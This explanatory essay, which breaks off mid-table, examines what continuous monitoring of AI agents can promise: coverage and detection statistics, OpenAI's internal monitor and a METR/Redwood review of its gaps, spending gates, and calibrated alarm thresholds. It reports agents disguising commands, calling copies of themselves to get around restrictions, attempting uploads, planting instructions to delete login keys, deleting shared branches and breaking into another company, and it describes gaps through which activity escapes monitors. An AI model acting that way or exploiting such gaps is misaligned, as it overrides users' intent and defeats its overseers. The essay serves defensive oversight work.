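# What continuous monitoring of AI agents can honestly promise

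## What a monitor does and what "continuous" means

Continuous monitoring of AI agents means recording what agents do in use and checking the record for failures and misconduct. Companies that run or sell agents offer it to reassure customers and regulators. The term doesn't specify how much of the agents' activity the company examines (coverage), how soon it notices a problem (latency) or how often it catches one (detection). Any claim about these has to allow for the fact that an agent may act differently when given the same task twice.

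### Agents, runs and chance

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a customer database, and that works through a task in steps. At each step the model receives everything that has happened so far and writes a response, often a call to a tool. The tool returns a result, which the model receives at the next step. A run is one complete episode, from the instruction to the last output.

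Agents are stochastic, meaning that chance affects what they do. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one token from that distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. At temperature zero it should always take the most likely token, but runs can still differ, because the hardware and the way a server groups requests cause small rounding differences that occasionally change which token is chosen.

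Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this matters. They ran coding agents built on three open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) ten times on each of 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. With identical settings, an agent solved 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points more of the tasks in its best pass than in its worst, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove this gap. Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one pair, both at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens matched exactly. Then the model's reasoning was worded slightly differently, one run looked in a single file while the other searched a whole directory, and only the second solved the task.

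One agent in the same experiment solved 34.4% of tasks on an average try. Given five tries, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 37.4% of tasks.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. They found that agents able to solve a task often fail to do so consistently. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, so a rule that looks for a fixed sequence may miss some runs.

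Sampling is only one reason an agent's results vary. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) identifies three sources of variation: randomness in the model and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and changes of plan between runs. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the surroundings also change over time, as companies migrate databases, change data formats and update tools. Longer tasks give all of these more chances to affect the result. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate ordinary business software, results varied most on tasks that spanned several applications, where an agent has more decisions to make and an early difference can affect more of the later steps.

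These experiments measured success at tasks, so they don't show how often agents misbehave. But misconduct can vary between runs in the same way, which makes one clean test run weak evidence. An agent that wrongly deletes something in one run out of twenty has a 95% chance of passing a single test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives this variability as one reason why testing before release needs monitoring after it. Monitoring that checks the record of a run can support strong conclusions about that run, as Koohestani (2025) notes in *AgentGuard*, but it proves nothing about the paths the agent did not take.

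### One run through the pipeline

A case from the AI company Anthropic shows the stages. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and takes its examples from an internal incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a body of code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

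First, software around the agent logs the instruction, the tool calls and the results. The later steps depend on this log, so an action that leaves no trace in it cannot raise an alarm.

Next, a monitor scores the activity. The monitor may be a list of fixed rules or a statistical model of the agent's usual behavior. Koohestani's AgentGuard, for example, learns how often an agent moves from one state of its work to another and uses this to compute the chance that the agent will finish the job. In auto mode, the monitor is a second language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the monitor to a bad decision.

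Thorough scoring is slow and expensive, so most pipelines need a filter. In auto mode, the monitor doesn't check file reads and edits inside the project folder. Every other action, including the delete command, goes to a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags get a slower second check, with written reasoning. The fast filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second check reduced this to 0.4%.

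In many pipelines, a human reviewer then reads the flagged runs and decides which alarms are correct. Auto mode instead blocks the deletion itself, gives the agent the reason and lets it look for a safer route. It stops the agent and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Because this check happens before the command executes, a correct alarm saves the branches. But the monitor must decide within moments, from a half-finished run, and every false alarm interrupts somebody's work. Reviewing afterwards is easier because the reviewer has the whole run, can take hours over it and can compare it with others. By then, though, the branches are gone, and the reviewer can only help repair the damage.

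Anthropic also does this kind of review. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it had a model grade sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, scoring how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) makes the same distinction between monitors that detect a violation and monitors that enforce a rule. A seller who says "monitored" may mean either, and which one they mean determines whether an alarm can come before the harm.

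### Four counts and the rates they give

To judge a monitor, we first have to specify its target behaviour, which is the kind of failure it is meant to catch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the target behaviour is deleting shared files without permission and that we know whether this happened in each of 1,000 runs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | 16 | 4 | 20 |
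| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all runs that contain the target behaviour, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate is the share of those 20 runs on which the monitor raised an alarm, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs on which the monitor raised an alarm, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 16 of 65, or about 25%.

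So even if a monitor catches four in five failures and flags only one in twenty harmless runs, about three in four of its alarms are false. Precision falls further as the target behaviour becomes rarer, even if the monitor stays the same. Accuracy does not reflect this problem. The monitor in the table judged 947 of the 1,000 runs correctly, an accuracy of 94.7%, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 98%.

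In daily operation a company sees only the alarm column. To learn about the four missed runs, it has to examine runs that raised no alarm, and many companies have little reason to pay for that. Anthropic's figures for auto mode show how hard the missing cells are to fill. The false alarm rate of 0.4% comes from 10,000 real tool calls by employees. The detection rate comes from 52 other real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and the monitor missed 17% of these, about nine. Anthropic gathered the 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. This excludes oversteps that nobody noticed, so the true miss rate may well be higher. Because the two sets were collected separately, they also don't give the base rate needed to calculate precision.

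### What is being counted

All four rates also depend on whether the unit is a step, a run or a day. Suppose a single agent produced the 1,000 runs above, at 50 runs a day and 40 steps a run. Assume that each bad run contains one bad step, that each alarm points to one step, which is the bad one if the alarm is correct, and that failures and alarms are spread randomly across the days. A day counts as caught if it contains a failure and the monitor raised an alarm at any time that day.

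| | Per step | Per run | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.05% | 2% | 64% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 99% |
| False alarm rate | 0.12% | 5% | 92% |
| Precision | 25% | 25% | 65% |

The monitor is the same in every column. The detection rate per day is 99% mostly because almost every day has an alarm of some sort. Counting by agent raises the rate to 100%, because the only agent misbehaved and set off an alarm. A seller could truthfully advertise either "99% detection" or "0.12% false alarms" from this table.

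Published figures mix units in the same way. In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands and auto mode blocked 937, a detection rate of 89% per planted command. In the same announcement, Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a block. This figure cannot be compared with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, because a session holds many tool calls and the 10% includes blocks that were correct.

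### The official meaning of "continuous"

In information security, "continuous monitoring" has had an official definition in the United States since 2011, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-137; Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011). The guideline defines it as maintaining ongoing awareness of security, vulnerabilities and threats to support decisions about risk. A footnote explains that "continuous" means organisations assess their controls and risks "at a frequency sufficient to support risk-based security decisions". It adds: "Data collection, no matter how frequent, is performed at discrete intervals." NIST's online glossary keeps the first part of that explanation.

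Continuous therefore means often enough for the risk involved. The guideline mentions measures that an organisation might compute hourly, daily or weekly, and policies that it would review at most once a year. It advises more frequent checks on things that change quickly, would do great damage if they failed or have known weaknesses. It also permits sampling where checking everything would cost too much, but warns that a sample may miss some of the variation in the whole. A company that examined one in fifty agent runs every night could call this continuous monitoring in the NIST sense if that was enough for its decisions about risk, which the company would largely judge for itself.

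The definition applies to security controls, the safeguards that an organisation has put in place, such as a firewall or a rule for closing old accounts. An agent monitor is such a safeguard, so under a literal reading of the guideline, the organisation should keep checking that the monitor works. This is a different job from using the monitor to check the agent. Dempsey and colleagues compare measurements that rest on unassessed controls to readings from an uncalibrated scale.

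A buyer who reads "our agents are continuously monitored" is likely to think that the company watches every action without a gap and notices trouble at once. Auto mode comes fairly close to this for the actions that reach its monitor, but it still missed 17% of the real oversteps. The word "continuous" doesn't specify a detection rate, whether or not it is meant this way.

Rao and colleagues, also writing for NIST, list how often to monitor AI systems among the unsettled questions. They define monitoring as any type of measurement, "potentially 'continuous'", and a participant at one of the workshops behind their study asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

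There are four main views of what a company can promise. The first is that it should watch nearly everything its agents do, since software can now read far more of their activity than people could. The second is that it should calibrate the alarm statistically, so that a stated error rate holds under stated assumptions. The third, more sceptical view is that it should expect little from any monitor where failures are rare, because false alarms then outnumber real ones and there are few failures to test against. The fourth and most cautious view is that it should state only what an outsider can check.

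## The case for watching nearly every action, and what a coverage figure counts

Some AI laboratories and vendors argue that a capable language model can now read almost everything their agents do, and that this gives real assurance. OpenAI has published some of the strongest figures supporting this view.

In March 2026 the company said that it monitored 99.9% of internal coding traffic, which comes from the coding agents its staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time, and it received everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

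OpenAI found agents disguising commands, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. Some also tried to plant instructions in their replies to users. After an automated program asked one agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began replying with made-up instructions, one of which would have deleted the user's login keys. OpenAI attributed this more to confusion than to intent. It had seen no sabotage and no scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal of its own. The problem was usually that an agent was too eager to finish its task.

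SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many because staff were testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported through other channels, and it found incidents that nobody had reported.

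### Why reading almost everything helps

People could not do this work. Even 10 million runs in five months comes to about 67,000 a day. At five minutes a run, a company would need about 700 full-time readers to keep up.

The usual alternative is to read a sample, but a sample misses most rare failures however good the monitor is. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on 80% of the bad runs it examines. If it examines a random 2% of runs, it will catch 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6%, of all bad runs, and even a perfect monitor would catch only 2%. If it examines 99.9% of runs, it will catch 79.9%. A company that wants to find and stop individual failures, and not just estimate how common they are, therefore has good reason to examine every run.

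Testing before release can miss an agent that goes wrong only occasionally. Wide coverage also makes up for this, because a monitor in use examines the run in which the agent goes wrong.

A monitor also needs to see the conversation, because an upload the user asked for and one the user forbade may use the same command. The agent's reasoning may reveal a plan before any action does, but companies disagree about whether to show it to the monitor. OpenAI gives its monitor the chain of thought, while Anthropic's auto mode withholds the agent's explanations.

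One objection is that OpenAI uses a model to monitor agents built on the same or similar models, and a scheming model might not report misbehaviour by a model like itself. OpenAI's researchers accept that they need to measure this risk. They say they also check every run with other monitors, including older models, and that most of the misbehaviour so far comes from overeagerness, which gives a monitor no obvious reason to hide it.

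The comparison with employees' reports is weaker evidence than it looks. Employees report what they notice, and what a person notices in passing is probably also easy for a monitor to catch. A perfect score on those cases doesn't show how well the monitor catches less obvious ones. Anthropic's detection rate for auto mode has the same limitation.

The 30 minutes cover only the time until a case goes to a reviewer, who then needs time to read it and act. The monitor checked actions after the agent had taken them. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster monitor could eventually check them beforehand.

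Still, OpenAI's March statement gives a share, a population and a time, all of which somebody could check. Companies often claim less. According to the one-line description of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, the company uses layered monitoring "so responders can intervene before incidents escalate". According to the description of its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, OpenAI "is strengthening monitoring, alignment, and security for frontier AI models". Both lines summarize longer pages, so it is reasonable for them to be brief. But "can intervene" would be true if responders had managed it once, and "strengthening" would be true of any improvement from any starting point. A customer who saw only the summaries could not work out how much activity OpenAI monitors or how often responders intervene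 in time.

### Rules that hold on every call

One kind of promise can be close to absolute. A company can write a precise rule and enforce it at a gate, which is software that every call of a certain type must pass through before it takes effect.

A gate can enforce a spending cap of $100 by keeping a running total of the agent's payments. When the agent asks to make a payment, the gate refuses if the payment would take the total above $100. Otherwise it lets the payment through and adds the amount to the total. Because the total starts at zero and no permitted payment can take it above $100, it stays within the cap however many payments the agent attempts.

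The total will be at most $100 however the agent behaves, even if it is confused, malicious or acting at random. The company can therefore make the promise without knowing a detection rate or a base rate.

A forbidden destination works in the same way. *When Your Model Games Its Own Tests* (2026) describes a setup for Codex that routes the agent's network traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server that connects only to sites on a list. The example list contains two public libraries of software packages and the code-hosting service GitHub. In the same setup, a model also checks for attempts to steal data, find passwords, weaken security or destroy things. The proxy only has to compare a name with a list, but the model has to judge each case, so it will make some mistakes, as Anthropic's auto mode does.

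The promise holds under three conditions, and each of them can fail in practice.

The promise holds only if the gate works correctly. Suppose the total stands at $80 and two requests for $15 arrive at the same moment. If the gate checks both against the old total, it will approve both and the agent will have spent $110. Engineers can prevent this by making the gate handle one request at a time. They also have to make sure that if the gate crashes, payments stop until it is running again.

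The rule has to capture the harm. A $100 cap doesn't stop an agent from spending $90 on the wrong thing. The cap may also apply to each agent when it should apply to their total. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex use by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. If each agent has its own $100 cap, three of them can spend $300. Many harms are also hard to turn into a precise rule. In the case of the deleted branches, the rule would have been "delete only what the user wants deleted", and no gate can look up what the user wants.

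Finally, every call must go through the gate. If the agent can also use a payment account that the gate doesn't control, the cap applies to only part of its spending. Closing every route around the gate is difficult even for a company that sets out to do it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that the company's own tests found ways out of environments meant to be isolated.

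A company that has tested its gate can therefore say, "No payment through this gate can take the total above $100." To say "our agents cannot spend more than $100", it must also know every way they could spend money. A company that claims to monitor 99.9% of its agents' activity has the same problem, because it has to know what all of that activity includes.

### An outside estimate of OpenAI's coverage

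From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, tried to measure how much of OpenAI's agent activity its monitoring covered. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the exercise. The pair could read OpenAI's code, its internal documentation and the monitor's prompts, and they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. Their work was separate from METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

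Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives METR's estimates of how much of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. The wider estimate covers traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through the Responses API, which software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. METR estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of this traffic was eligible, with "substantial uncertainty in both directions". For the part that came from internal Codex agents, the estimate was 99.2%.

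The 75% and 99.9% figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that OpenAI overstated its coverage.

| | OpenAI's statement | METR's wider estimate | METR's Codex estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 99.9% | About 75% to 94% | 99.2% |
| Population | Internal coding traffic | Internal agent traffic through the Responses API, from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | The part of that traffic from internal Codex agents |
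| Date | March 2026 | On and before July 21, 2026 | On and before July 21, 2026 |
| What it counts | Monitored | Eligible for monitoring | Eligible for monitoring |

The 99.9% and 99.2% figures are the most comparable, since both concern coding agents, but they are four months apart, and "coding traffic" may include tools other than Codex. If both figures covered the same tools, the unmonitored share would have grown from one request in 1,000 to eight in 1,000. OpenAI's figure may well have been correct in March, but it doesn't describe all of OpenAI's agents or coverage in July.

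*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR confirmed the monitor received the full record of what the agent saw, with minor exceptions. The exercise also found weaknesses in the system. OpenAI says it has patched them, but METR had not evaluated the patches when Reuters published *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). OpenAI was expanding its monitoring at the time, so the estimates don't describe its coverage today.

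METR's estimate for the wider population includes Codex traffic, nearly all of which OpenAI covered, so most of the uncovered traffic must have come from other agents. METR's public summary doesn't give Codex's share of the total, but suppose it was half. The uncovered Codex traffic would then be 0.8% of that half, or 0.4% of the total. Since between 6% and 25% of the total was uncovered, other agents would have produced between 93% and 98% of the uncovered traffic, and OpenAI would have covered between 51% and 89% of those agents' traffic.

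### Eligible, examined and reviewed

METR counted traffic as eligible if OpenAI intended it to reach a monitor. Some of that traffic may not have arrived. The possible reasons Bot Mutiny lists are errors, bugs and load shedding, in which an overloaded system drops some of its work.

The difference can be large. METR estimated that roughly 10% of eligible Codex traffic probably went unmonitored between May and July 2026 because of a gap in coverage. OpenAI's staff had already found the gap, and they closed it during the exercise. The estimate is very uncertain, since OpenAI had not logged the data needed to make it properly. If it is right, the monitor examined about 90% of the 99.2% of Codex traffic that was eligible, or about 89% of the total. By comparison, OpenAI's data suggested that errors in the monitor itself affected fewer than 0.2% of requests.

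"Examined" can also mean several things. OpenAI now divides its monitoring into four automated layers followed by a human response. The lowest layer is activation probes, small classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal calculations. Above it are a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates and a further automated investigation. A company with a similar system might run probes, which take little compute, on all traffic, have a model read a tenth of it and investigate one run in 1,000. It could then truthfully report coverage of 100%, 10% or 0.1%, depending on which layer it counted.

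Counting only what people review would give an even lower figure. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert in OpenAI's first five months of monitoring. If people read only those, they read at most about one in 10,000, taking "tens of millions" to mean 10 million and counting each conversation as one run. This is fine, because the monitor is meant to spare people from reading the rest. But a customer who hears that a company "reviews 99.9% of agent activity" may well think a person is doing the reviewing.

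### How 99.9% can be 80%

A hypothetical company shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Its staff use a coding agent, and the company monitors 99.9% of that agent's runs. It also has research agents on a separate in-house system, which it doesn't monitor at all. In one month the coding agent produces 800,000 runs and the research agents produce 200,000.

The monitor examines 799,200 of the million runs, or about 80%. The company can accurately say "we monitor 99.9% of coding runs", but shortening this to "we monitor 99.9% of runs" overstates coverage by about 20 percentage points.

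The answer changes again if the company counts tokens or agents instead of runs. Suppose the coding runs average 50,000 tokens each and the research runs average 600,000. Suppose also that 9,500 agents use the coding tool and that there are 500 research agents.

| What the company counts | Coding tool | Research agents | Coverage of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |
| Runs | 800,000 | 200,000 | 80% |
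| Tokens | 40 billion | 120 billion | 25% |

Here an agent counts as covered if the company monitors the system it works on. All three percentages describe the same month and the same monitor. A claim about "traffic" could refer to any of these counts, or to requests or tool calls.

The right unit depends on the purpose. Tokens reflect how much text the monitor has to read, but a long research report may contain no risky action, while a short run may contain a command that deletes a database. For a promise about harmful actions, the most useful denominator is probably the number of actions that could cause the harm, such as payments or deletions. For a promise about an agent's plans, which may take many steps to emerge, it makes more sense to count whole runs, and to count a run as examined only if the monitor received all of it.

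These counts grow at different speeds. Johnston and colleagues found that in the first half of 2026, the number of active Codex users rose more than fivefold, while the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Inside OpenAI, the median researcher produced more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, counting Codex and ChatGPT together, and the median employee in a legal role produced 13 times as many. If a company covers its lawyers' agents but not its researchers', growth like this will lower the share of tokens it covers while the share of users it covers stays the same.

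Rapid growth in agent use also makes any coverage figure go out of date quickly. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay. Suppose that a company with 99.9% coverage doubles its traffic in a month, and that only 90% of the new traffic goes through monitored systems. For every 1,000 old requests, the monitor still examines 999, but it examines only 900 of the 1,000 new ones, so overall coverage falls to about 95%.

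### What lies outside the count

The total may also leave out whole systems. METR's range of 75% to 94% excludes agents that ran on OpenAI's internal research inference service (a separate system for running models). METR's two researchers could not work out how much traffic that service carried, even with access to the company's code and staff. Constantin (2026) adds in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that when the exercise began, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning training runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. However, OpenAI had told METR that it monitored some training runs between March and June.

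Activity usually escapes monitoring for a reason, and that reason may be connected with the risk. A missing 20% would matter less if it were a random sample of everything the agents did, because the company could then assume that misconduct was about as common there as in the rest.

In March OpenAI said that the uncovered part of its coding traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from bespoke or local setups. These are tools that someone has built for a special purpose or runs on their own machine, and they may well give agents unusual permissions. The risk is clearer for models in development. OpenAI points out that they may not have completed their safety training, so they can be expected to misbehave more often than released models, though they may work in closed environments where they can do less damage. Load shedding isn't random either, because it happens when the system is busiest, which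 may be when a large group of agents is working on something together.

Suppose that at the invented company, one coding run in 10,000 and one research run in 1,000 contain the target behaviour. The 800,000 coding runs then include 80 bad runs, and the monitor examines nearly all of them. The 200,000 research runs include 200, and it examines none. So the monitor examines about 80% of all runs but only about 80 of the 280 bad ones, or 29%. If it raises an alarm on 80% of the bad runs it examines, the company catches about 64, or 23% of all bad runs.

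In general, the share of all bad runs that a company catches is *q* × *d*, where *q* is the share of bad runs that fall within the examined part and *d* is the detection rate on examined runs. Coverage equals *q* only if bad runs are equally common inside and outside that part. A company with 80% coverage that has never looked at the other 20% can't tell whether this is true, because the monitor's records contain nothing about the runs it never received. If the research agents were unusually safe, *q* would be higher than the coverage figure, as happens when a company monitors its riskiest systems first.

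An organisation can estimate how common the target behaviour is in uncovered runs by thoroughly examining a random sample of them. To draw that sample, it needs a list of the uncovered runs, which the monitor cannot supply.

METR therefore recommends that a company carefully count all inference, meaning every time it runs a model, and compare the count with the monitor's logs. In the simplest version, each request gets an identifier when it reaches the computers that run the model. The company later matches these identifiers with those in the monitor's logs, and any request without a match went unexamined. The denominator then comes from a system separate from the monitor, and it includes requests from tools the monitoring team has never heard of, so long as they use the company's computers. METR also recommends, as Cross reports, that unmonitored requests require explicit approval. The company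 would then have a list of exceptions, with someone responsible for each, to publish beside the percentage.

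## The case for alarms with calibrated error rates

A company that examines every run still has to decide when its monitor should raise an alarm. Many monitors score how suspicious a run looks and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold the company has chosen. Some statisticians argue that the company can choose this threshold so that it can prove a limit on the monitor's error rate. The proof requires labelled past runs, a fixed rule and explicitly stated assumptions, but it holds however the monitor produces its scores.

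An accurate score doesn't by itself limit the false alarm rate, as *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) shows with an example. Suppose a monitor estimates each run's chance of success exactly right, giving 99,000 runs a 0.5% chance and 1,000 runs a 50% chance. The company flags every run with a chance of 1% or less, hoping to keep false alarms to 1%. About 995 of the runs would have succeeded, and the company flags 495 of those, so the false alarm rate is about 50%.

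### Setting a threshold on past runs

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple rule for choosing the threshold. To limit false alarms, the company collects a calibration set of *n* past runs that it has labelled harmless. The monitor scores every step, and the company keeps only the highest score from each run, because one high score is enough to raise an alarm.

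Limiting the false-alarm rate at each check would be too weak to keep it low over a whole run. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each independent check will wrongly flag 40% of harmless runs with ten checks and 64% of those with twenty.

For each possible threshold, the company then works out what share of the calibration runs would have raised an alarm. It chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

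(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × observed false alarm rate + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest false alarm rate it will accept. The term 1 / (*n* + 1) treats the next run as a false alarm in advance, since the company doesn't know its score yet.

Suppose the company has 199 harmless runs and a limit of 5%. If *k* of the runs would raise an alarm, the left side is (*k* + 1)/200, which is at most 5% when *k* is at most 9. The company therefore sets the threshold as low as it can while keeping alarms to at most 9 of the runs.

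The proof relies on exchangeability, the assumption that past and future runs come from the same source, so that their order carries no information. If the next harmless run is ranked by score with the 199 old ones and there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places. It raises an alarm only if it is among the ten highest, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

The same rule works for other errors, as long as moving the threshold in one direction never increases them. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the true error can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. False alarms meet the condition because raising the threshold never adds any. But raising it can remove correct alarms as well as false ones, so precision, the share of alarms that are correct, may rise or fall and doesn't meet the condition.

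With a 5% limit, 10,000 harmless runs a day could still produce 500 false alarms. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 42 hours, a full day's work for five people. To get down to five false alarms a day, the company would need a limit of 0.05%. By the same formula, that requires at least 1,999 harmless calibration runs, none of which may raise an alarm. A busy company can probably collect that many, but the monitor will also miss more failures at the higher threshold.

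### Limiting missed detections

The company can also use the rule to limit missed detections. It then needs a calibration set of labelled failures, and it picks the highest threshold that still catches enough of them. If the monitor misses *k* of *m* failures, a 5% limit requires (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1) ≤ 5%. The company therefore needs at least 19 labelled failures, and if it has exactly 19, the monitor must catch them all. Otherwise, it can meet the limit only by raising an alarm on every run.

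Anthropic's auto mode would not have met a 5% limit on misses. That limit would allow one miss on the 52 real oversteps in its test, and auto mode missed about nine.

A company can set limits on both kinds of error, but there may be no threshold that meets both. For example, a 5% limit on false alarms might require a threshold of at least 0.8, while a 5% limit on misses requires one of at most 0.6. The company then has to relax a limit or find a better scoring method.

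### Why a guarantee on average may not be enough

The limit from conformal risk control holds on average over both the calibration data and the new case, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. But a company usually calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months. If its 199 calibration runs had unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low, and every later run will have the same raised chance of a false alarm.

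Gao gives the formula for how much the true false alarm rate varies. If the runs are independent and the threshold is the *r*th highest of *n* scores, this rate follows a beta distribution with parameters *r* and *n* − *r* + 1. When the threshold is the tenth highest of 199 scores, the mean rate is 5%, but the true rate has a 46% chance of being above 5% and a 5% chance of being above about 7.8%.

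The same spread shows up in practice. Angelopoulos and colleagues used their rule on a model that outlines growths in images of the gut, setting a 10% limit on the share of the growth that the model misses. Over 1,000 random divisions of the images into calibration and test sets, the model missed 9.87% on average. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so the model must have missed more than 10% in many divisions, although some of the variation comes from the test images.

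*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) had already described a stronger guarantee. The company computes an upper confidence bound on the true error rate at each threshold, then chooses the most sensitive threshold whose bound is within the limit. For errors that either happen or don't, such as false alarms, the paper recommends the exact binomial bound. The table compares the two guarantees for a 5% limit on false alarms.

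| | On average | With 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest harmless runs needed | 19 | 59 |
| Alarms allowed among 199 harmless runs | 9 | 4 |
| Average true false alarm rate | 5% | 2.5% |
| Chance that the true rate is above 5% | 46% | 3% |

The stronger guarantee requires a higher threshold, which catches fewer failures. Gao points out that it also requires the calibration runs to be independent, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. If a company's 199 runs are repeated attempts at only 20 tasks, it has much less evidence than 199 independent runs would provide.

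### Adding up evidence during a run

A threshold on the highest score ignores the rest of the run. Ten slightly odd steps may be a stronger sign of trouble than one very odd step, so a company may want to add up the evidence as the run goes on. But it will then check the total after every step, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. One solution is to treat the evidence as winnings from a fair bet.

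Suppose each step looks either normal or odd. Whatever came before, a step has a 10% chance of looking odd in a harmless run and a 30% chance in a failing one. An imaginary gambler starts the run with $1 and bets that it is failing. Each odd step multiplies the money by 30/10, or 3, and each normal step multiplies it by 70/90, or about 0.78. In a harmless run the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 70/90, which is 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. In a failing run the money tends to grow.

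The gambler's money is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence. If the run is harmless, the expected value of an e-process is at most 1, no matter when the company chooses to stop and look. The chance that it ever reaches 1/α in a harmless run is then at most α, by an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, now called Ville's inequality.

For α = 5%, the target is $20. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching it. Because the bet is fair, the expected final amount is at most $1. If the chance of reaching $20 is *p*, this expected amount is at least 20 × *p*, so *p* can't be more than 1/20. The company can therefore check after every step, in a run of any length, and still wrongly flag at most 5% of harmless runs. In this example, three odd steps in a row would raise an alarm, since they turn $1 into $27.

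The 5% limit depends on the company knowing the true frequencies. If 15% of steps in harmless runs look odd, rather than 10%, the expected multiplier is about 1.11. The gambler's money then tends to grow in harmless runs too, and the limit no longer holds.

Sadhuka and colleagues built e-valuator to deal with this. It uses one part of the labelled runs to train a simple classifier for each step, which estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. E-valuator uses the other part to set the alarm threshold with a high-probability rule like the one above, instead of the fixed 1/α. If the estimates are poor, e-valuator will catch fewer failures, but the limit on false alarms will still hold.

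The tests of e-valuator used six datasets of mathematics problems and factual questions, with two tool-using agents and the model Claude Sonnet 4. A run counted as failing if it ended in a wrong answer. On one set of questions, with a false alarm limit of 40%, e-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly flagged 31% of successful ones. A single threshold on the original scores, set by the same high-probability rule, also stayed within the limit but caught only 36% of failing runs. A version of Ville's threshold that relied on the estimated ratios caught 84% but exceeded the limit, with a false alarm rate of 41%.

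A 40% limit would be far too loose for catching misconduct, but it may suit a company that wants to stop hopeless runs early. On a set of mathematics problems, e-valuator used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy. That is a modest gain, since accuracy fell by almost as much as token use. The other methods that Sadhuka and colleagues compared needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

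### How well the limits hold in tests

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, asked whether a company needs a monitor as elaborate as e-valuator. They tested a simple monitor that raises an alarm the first time a safety score drops below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold in two ways, one that gives the guarantee on average and one that gives it with high probability. They compared these with two versions of e-valuator, one using Ville's threshold of 1/α and one using a threshold calibrated on labelled runs. All four monitors received the same scores and calibration data.

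| Material | What counted as unsafe | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
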